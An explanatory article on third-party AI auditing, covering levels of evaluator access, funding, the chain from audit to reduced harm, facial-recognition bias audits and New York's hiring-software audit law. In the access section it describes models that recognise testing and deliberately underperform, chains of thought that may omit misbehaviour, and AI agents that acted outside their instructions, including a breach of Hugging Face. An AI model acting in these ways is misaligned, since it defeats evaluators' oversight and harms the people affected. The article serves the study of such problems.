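# Third-party AI auditing and independent benchmarking: who audits, what access they get, and whether audits reduce harm

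## What third-party audits and independent benchmarks are

In third-party AI auditing, an organisation that an AI company neither owns nor controls checks the company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. Independent benchmarking is narrower. Outsiders write a fixed set of tasks, run many AI systems on it and publish the scores. Both exist because the companies that build AI know far more about it than the people who use, regulate or insure it, and have commercial reasons to describe it favourably. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but outsiders also check narrower products such as facial recognition and hiring software.

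Asking companies to publish more would close only part of the gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Other industries solve this by letting an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion about it.

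Much of the early outside testing of AI took place without the companies' help. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica tested a program that courts used to predict reoffending, and in 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the errors of commercial facial analysis software on faces of different skin tones. Cooperation with frontier developers came later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments starting in March 2023, with GPT-4 and Claude, and Britain and the United States set up government testing institutes from late 2023. In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices.

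### First, second and third parties

Older industries classify checks by who carries them out. A bakery that tests its own bread for traces of nuts is making a first-party check. The check is second-party if a supermarket that buys the bread sends an inspector, or if the bakery hires a laboratory to run tests that the bakery designed. It is third-party if an independent certifier inspects the bakery against a published food-safety standard and decides whether the bakery passes.

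The same division applies to AI. A developer's safety team does a first-party check when it tests a new model and reports the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's properties and risks. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it is doing a second-party check.

Hired specialists are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three roles for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods, and supplementing the developer's staff. The Forum calls all of this third-party work, but a biologist who designs questions for a developer's internal use is lending expertise to the company, which is second-party checking in the terms used here. The Forum itself describes such work as "less about evaluating claims".

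An auditor's independence is better judged by who chooses the methods, who writes the conclusion and who can stop its publication than by who pays, since accountants also take fees from the companies they audit. By those three tests, even the prominent arrangements of 2026 are only partly independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers and, according to two people familiar with the talks, seeking significant control over what those reviewers could publish.

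### Audit, evaluation and benchmark

An audit checks something against a set of rules, as when an accountant compares a shop's books with the accounting rules and signs an opinion. An evaluation measures something without setting a pass mark, as when a physiotherapist measures how much weight an injured knee can bear. A benchmark is like a school examination, in which every candidate faces the same paper and marking scheme, so the scores are comparable.

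An AI audit might check whether a developer kept its published promise to test every model for hacking ability before release. An evaluation might test whether a particular model can break into a practice network. A benchmark might consist of several hundred math problems with known answers.

Auditors often use evaluations and benchmark scores as evidence, but neither can replace the auditor's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens. A high score might mean that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or only that it has learned general microbiology. The auditor has to decide which interpretation is right, and then whether that finding breaches a standard.

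An audit presupposes a standard, and frontier AI often lacks a usable one. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives assurance that information is accurate or that standards are met. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that outsiders mostly measured what models could do and seldom confirmed specific company claims, partly because the claims were too vague to check. Much of what people call AI auditing is therefore, strictly speaking, evaluation.

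### The ladder of access

The shallowest form of access is the public product, the app or website that any customer can open. Testers need nobody's permission to use it, and they see what real users encounter, with all the safeguards switched on. It is the right choice for some questions, such as whether a company catches people who misuse its service. That test would mean little if the company knew the tester's account and treated it differently.

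Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A public app offers this too, but the term usually refers to a programming interface, through which an evaluator can send thousands of inputs, hold the settings constant, and compare the answers to two questions that differ in a single word. If the developer opens the interface early, this testing can happen before release. Some developers also provide a "helpful-only" version with minimal safeguards, so that the evaluator can tell whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the ability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. However, the model may be able to produce worse outputs than any the evaluator finds. Brundage and colleagues also list practical obstacles: tight limits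 on the number of queries, updates in the middle of a test, and providers that switch to a weaker model at busy times without notice.

An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can begin to see why the model behaved as it did. For example, two models may fail the same hacking task with outputs that look identical, even though one lacked the skill and the other worked out that it was being tested and held back. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which outsiders had rarely seen before. A chain of thought may leave out some of what the model computed, so finding no sign of misbehavior in it is weaker evidence than finding one.

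Testing intermediate checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training, can show which stage of training introduced a behaviour, while testing only the finished model can show that the behaviour exists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. These checkpoints may not have been very early, since before 2026 outsiders rarely got a model more than a few weeks ahead of release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a breach of that AI-hosting company by OpenAI's agents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to sell or supply the deeper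 kind of evaluation it recommends, but its point about timing still holds.

White-box access lets auditors work directly with a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the values computed as the model runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that this allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that no prompt brought out. Activations can show signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, even when its written reasoning never mentions a test.

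None of this shows how a company uses its model. An evaluator needs access to documents and staff to learn whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, who approved the release, and on what evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The ladder is not strictly cumulative here, because an evaluator can have access to a company's files without access to the model's weights, or to the weights without the files.

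Employee-like access makes auditors less dependent on what the company decides to hand over. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that nothing important is missing. An evaluator who can search internal systems and talk to staff may find things that nobody thought, or wished, to mention. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

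An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, may not have all of that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks on site will not give it employee-like access, and that OpenAI will decide each request for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for its team of six. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive.

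### Who does the checking, and who pays

| Type of organisation | Examples | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR, Transluce | Donations and grants |
| Commercial firms | Accenture, Irregular | Fees, often from the company under test |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxes |
| Academics and journalists | Joy Buolamwini at MIT, ProPublica | University salaries, research grants, newsroom budgets |
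| Benchmark makers | Epoch AI, ARC Prize Foundation | Donations, grants and sometimes contracts with developers |

A nonprofit that refuses fees still needs things only the developer can provide. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but takes free model access and usage credits. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to cooperate on the next one, and this dependence on goodwill seems harder to remove than dependence on fees.

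Commercial auditors are often paid by the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that predates AI. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

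Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they have mostly relied on developers' consent to test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists. Academics and journalists can work without anyone's consent, but only with low levels of access. Benchmark makers can test any public model, but their results are less useful if developers obtain the questions in advance.

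### From an audit to less harm

An audit reduces harm only if six things happen in order, so finding a fault is not enough by itself. It helps to check each case in the later sections against all six, since an audit can succeed at five and fail at the sixth.

1. The auditor can see the problem. Access decides this. No amount of skill with a released model will uncover an internal system that the company never disclosed.
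2. The auditor finds it. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators have typically had a few weeks at most, often only days, and a fraction of the developer's computing budget.
3. The auditor reports it truthfully. Fees, hopes of future access and contract terms all bear on this. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information from Transluce's report, which also may not include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
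4. Someone with power learns of it. That may be a regulator, a large customer, the public or the company's own board. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a finding can reach people with authority over the company without reaching the public.
5. The company acts. Sometimes it does: Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch.
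6. The action works. A developer may train a model to refuse the exact requests in a report while slightly different wording still succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, acknowledges that such training often changes behaviour only shallowly and leaves the harmful capability within reach.

If each of the six links held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

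Expecting an audit may also lead a company to fix safety problems beforehand, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This benefit is real but very hard to measure, because a clean report looks the same whether the company prepared well or the auditor missed something. Clean reports can also make people overconfident. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the much smaller assurance that auditors actually offer. A hospital that reads "no serious risks found" after two weeks of black-box testing might use a model where it would otherwise have hesitated.

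## Public audits of facial recognition, 2018 to 2019

In the late 2010s, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and other companies rented face-processing software to developers, who built it into their own products. Facial analysis software estimates attributes of the person in a photo, such as sex or age. Facial recognition software estimates whether two photos show the same person, for example when police compare a surveillance image with their mugshots. The best-known audits of the period tested facial analysis, and critics disputed how far the results applied to facial recognition.

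According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the first of these audits began by accident while Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, was building an art installation that tracked viewers' heads. The installation's commercial software worked unreliably on darker faces, so her team had to rely on a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it. She then submitted photos of herself to other commercial programs. Several found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

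### How Gender Shades worked

The photo sets researchers normally used were poorly suited to measuring this problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a set released by the US government. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, their populations were near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour, and government websites published the portraits under permissive licences. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, with types I to III counted as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women.

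In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three products that label a face as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. They needed no permission because they used the services as any software developer could. This black-box access also lowered the legal risk researchers face when they probe a product in ways its terms forbid.

| Share of faces mislabelled, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
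|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

For women with the darkest skin, two of the three products were wrong almost 47% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing. A customer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were usable.

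Photo quality was not the main cause of the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper. "Gender Shades" also analysed South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not have been the whole cause either. The paper suggests that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

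No published standard set an acceptable error rate for such products, so by a strict definition this was an evaluation and not an audit. The implicit standard was that a product should work about equally well for everyone.

Timnit Gebru was a graduate student at Stanford when she and Joy Buolamwini did the research for "Gender Shades". By the time the paper came out, she had moved to Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies tested. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, but anyone could check them by rebuilding the photo set from the published method.

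### The retest

"Gender Shades" followed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker before they publish a flaw. Its authors sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017 without naming any of them in it. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

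On 21 August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its product to police. Kairos was a small firm that had responded publicly to Gender Shades. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported large improvements at the three companies that Gender Shades had named.

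| Darker-skinned women mislabelled | Named in Gender Shades? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

Chance cannot account for changes this large. Microsoft's product went from mislabelling about 56 of the darker-skinned women to mislabelling about four.

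### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not among the named companies, still had error rates similar to those of the named companies fifteen months earlier. This is evidence against the possibility that facial analysis was improving everywhere and the named companies would have improved anyway.

The two companies are a weak comparison group, though, because there are only two and they were not chosen at random. Nobody tested their products on the portraits in 2017, so their error rates could have been even higher then and falling fast. Kairos is especially hard to interpret. Its chief executive had already written about Gender Shades, so the company knew of the problem, yet its product still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. That could mean that companies respond more to being named in an audit than to knowing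 about the problem, or only that a small company needs longer to retrain a model.

The timing also weakens the case that Buolamwini's audit led IBM to build its new model. Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the model for about eight to nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". The work therefore began around mid-2017, half a year before IBM received the audit results. Puri also said that IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark, so the audit may have changed what IBM checked even if it didn't prompt the new model.

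The evidence that the audit caused the improvements is stronger for Microsoft, which referred to Gender Shades when it announced its update. Megvii said little in English about why it changed Face++. It seems likely that the audit sped up and directed the improvements, but these data cannot show how much error rates would have fallen without it.

### Fixing the test or fixing the product

A company could also improve its score by tuning its software to the parliamentarians' faces. The photo set had not been shared at the time of the retest, but the paper described it in enough detail to rebuild, and IBM had tested its new model on a replica.

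In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) partly checked whether the audited companies' improvement carried over to unfamiliar faces. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on new photos of 80 celebrities. They measured each product's accuracy gap between the group it handled best and the group it handled worst. On labelling gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. The improvement therefore carried over, and Clarifai's result suggests that the celebrity photos were not simply too easy.

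The improvement did not extend to age estimation by the same products. When an estimate within eight years counted as correct, the accuracy gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and results were again worst for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. Each group contained only twenty celebrities, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the choice of celebrities is unlikely to explain the difference between a gap of 29 points and one of less than a point.

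Amazon's near-zero gap may not be a second success for public naming. *Actionable Auditing* named the company in January 2019, but Amazon says it had already made significant improvements in November 2018, so publication cannot have prompted those.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed *Actionable Auditing*, which had tested its face software, Rekognition. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading. His main complaint was that the paper had tested facial analysis and that people would draw conclusions about facial recognition, a separate feature built with different technology and data.

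He also objected that the paper did not give its confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore matches below 99%. The threshold can greatly change the result. IBM counted only answers above 99% confidence on its replica of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17.0%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether customers apply a threshold, and at least one did not. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office that used Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

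Wood also objected that the auditors had tested a version from before the November update, and that Amazon could not reproduce their results. In its own test on more than 12,000 photos, divided evenly among six ethnic groups, Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one. She also pointed out that Amazon had published too little about its photos for anyone to assess its claim. Ethnic labels are also a rough guide to skin colour, which is why Gender Shades had used a skin scale. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers sided with the auditors, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

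Amazon was right about the limits of the test. Wrongly guessing someone's sex is different from making a false match, and neither paper estimates how likely Rekognition is to point police to the wrong person. Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search. Those reasons justify testing the feature, but the test does not measure the accuracy of matching.

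### Government tests of face matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured matching directly, using algorithms that developers submitted for testing. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms, most of which performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, where software compares two photos, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. So the concern behind Gender Shades applied to recognition across much of the industry, though not to every product. According to NIST's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces, some highly accurate algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false matches.

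Error rates still differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables were last updated in March 2025, compares each algorithm's false-match rates by region of birth, age group and sex. According to NIST, better cameras can reduce missed matches, but false-match rates differ between groups even when every photo is excellent. One possible reason is that the training data contained too few faces from some groups.

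Overall accuracy has risen a great deal. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, says error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, for cooperative subjects in controlled settings. It also finds that gaps between groups remain, and that they may be larger with surveillance images than with the good photos used in most tests. Customers do not always have the improved software. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, and Buolamwini had made a similar argument against Amazon.

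### A better score and less harm

Gender Shades clearly led the companies to act, which is the fifth of the six links in the chain from an audit to less harm. It is much harder to establish whether it reduced harm. Police rarely arrest a person because software guessed their sex wrongly, so the fall from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft can't be used to estimate how many arrests were avoided.

The audits may have done more by changing who could buy the technology than by making it more accurate. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption and argued that even accurate tools invite abuse. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using facial recognition earlier that month. In June 2020, during the protests over race and policing that followed the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police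 use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests were the obvious trigger, but campaigners and Amazon shareholders had been citing Gender Shades in the two years since its publication.

Police could still buy from other companies. According to FAS, 10% of US police departments use face recognition, and at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, had been linked to it as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen. These counts cannot show whether the technology has become more or less dangerous, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests go undocumented or how many searches police run.

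Greater accuracy could coincide with more mistaken arrests if it leads police to run more searches. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when a search compares one photo with many others. At a false-match rate of 0.00003 per comparison, the setting NIST uses for its comparison of false matches, checking one photo against a million others would produce about 30 false matches on average.

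Several of the known cases involved failures that no benchmark of the software would have caught. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police identified him from a grainy picture of a partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

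IBM responded to the shortcomings Gender Shades exposed in facial recognition software by assembling a more varied set of faces, called Diversity in Faces, from photos on Flickr. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people pictured nor those who uploaded the photos had agreed to this use.

Rules about how police use a match address the problem more directly, if police follow them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. According to Osorio's complaint, a match was already only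 a lead under the department's policy.

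## Audits of hiring software and New York City's audit law

Many American employers use software to screen job applicants, for example by ranking CVs or scoring recorded interviews. Federal agencies have long had a rough test for discrimination in hiring, called the four-fifths rule. They generally suspect discrimination when an employer's selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

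To apply the rule, an auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a program passes 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this threshold is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. An employer may be able to justify a low ratio and can still lose a lawsuit despite a high one.

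### Two audits that companies volunteered for

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In spring 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. In the case ORCAA looked at, the employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates in person, rejected the lowest-ranked, and had a human review the rest.

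ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls its audit of HireVue "an extended conversation". ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail, and read HireVue's documents on how it built and tested its models. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the think tank Brookings, ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test the models itself.

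The audit found one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, and the difference disappeared. However, ORCAA gives no figures on whether the affected candidates did better, and it relied on HireVue's own statement that the company had made the changes.

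HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments around the same time. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) covered the two developments together, but ORCAA records that the phase-out began before the audit.

The dispute was over how HireVue described the result. In its press release, HireVue (2021) said ORCAA had audited a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

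The word "representative" matters because ORCAA had not examined HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews at a particular client. Brookings notes that a model trained on performance reviews can learn the reviewers' biases. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so the good result probably didn't come from an easy test. Still, a customer who read only the press release would have thought the audit covered more than it did. Critics call this "audit washing", the use of a limited audit to make a product look fairer than the evidence shows.

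Academics at Northeastern University went much further in their audit of pymetrics, a startup that screens candidates with psychological games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on game results from 50 to 100 high-performing employees. It then tested the model on more than 10,000 earlier players whose sex and ethnicity it knew. The company said it never deployed a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 in that test.

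In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (March 2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked this claim by reading pymetrics' source code and analysing its data. They also looked for ways a careless or dishonest employee could get around the test. They found that the software did what pymetrics said and had adequate safeguards. This was an audit in the strict sense, with the four-fifths rule as its standard.

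According to Brookings, pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant that arrived before the results, and the researchers kept the right to publish, although the code and data stayed confidential. The researchers did not tell the company beforehand what the audit would involve, and they chose some of the seven models at random. Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. According to a note in it, they contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

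The good result covers only the test before deployment, because Wilson and colleagues did not check how real applicants fared afterwards. Brookings notes that they also did not publish the finished models' bias statistics.

Brookings thinks it is relevant that the academics had other income while ORCAA depended on its clients. That is plausible, but the academics also had far more access, so two audits are not enough to separate the effect of funding from the effect of access.

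### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require audits of commercial hiring software. It enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received notice.

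The employer first has to decide whether the law covers its software. The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city interprets this phrase narrowly, to include only cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

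Two companies can therefore use the same program and have different duties. The law applies to a company that interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores, but not to one that gives the score 30% of the weight and a manager's reading of the CV 70%. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public comments on the city's draft rules. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" wording would let employers declare themselves exempt. The city kept the wording, as industry groups wanted.

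An employer with a covered tool must then find an independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. The auditor does not need a licence. Most employers rent their software, but the law puts this duty on them, partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the software selects people outright, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

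An impact ratio based on the median is a poor measure of disparity when an employer interviews only the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year but notes that the law does not define a violation, which could be counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. The city relies on complaints to find offenders, and the law gives applicants no right to sue.

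The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the software. Using a covered tool without publishing results breaks the law, even if the tool would score 0.95. The city hoped that applicants would avoid employers with poor results and that employers would press software companies for fairer products.

### Why so few employers post an audit

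In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students acted as keen job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The study does not show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law's definition does not cover the software it uses. It may also have posted an audit that the students failed to find. Some employers may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or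 in breach.

Many employers seem to consider themselves exempt. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they were right. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Some employers are probably withholding audits. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because a published ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for an applicant's lawyer or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and a company's lawyers may consider the city's fine a smaller risk. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic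 areas. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the published audits are worth

In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. These findings are largely compatible. The 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, about 30 per report, so a few low ratios can be spread over many audits. A low ratio can also appear by chance when there are that many comparisons and some groups are small, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

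A more serious problem is that auditors often don't know who the applicants are. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Take an audit with a selection rate of 50% for men, and with 40 of 100 women selected, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. Now add 60 applicants of unknown sex:

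- If all 60 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 160, or 25%, and the ratio 0.5.
- If all 60 were women and the software selected them all, the rate would be 100 ÷ 160, or 62.5%, and the ratio 1.25.

Under this worst-case method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share was still 28%.

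Some of the data had little to do with the employer that posted the audit. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to include results from the same analyses. The rules also allow "test data" when real data is scarce, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not have revealed any bias in the software.

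Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, whose accounts help explain these weaknesses. The software company usually holds the data, and the law doesn't require the company to hand it over. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. Others described nondisclosure agreements between employers and software companies that blocked access altogether.

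Auditors also described colleagues guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because women are half the country's population. Another auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The group interviewed was small, and not every firm with published audits agreed to take part. But the interviewees earn money from the law, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

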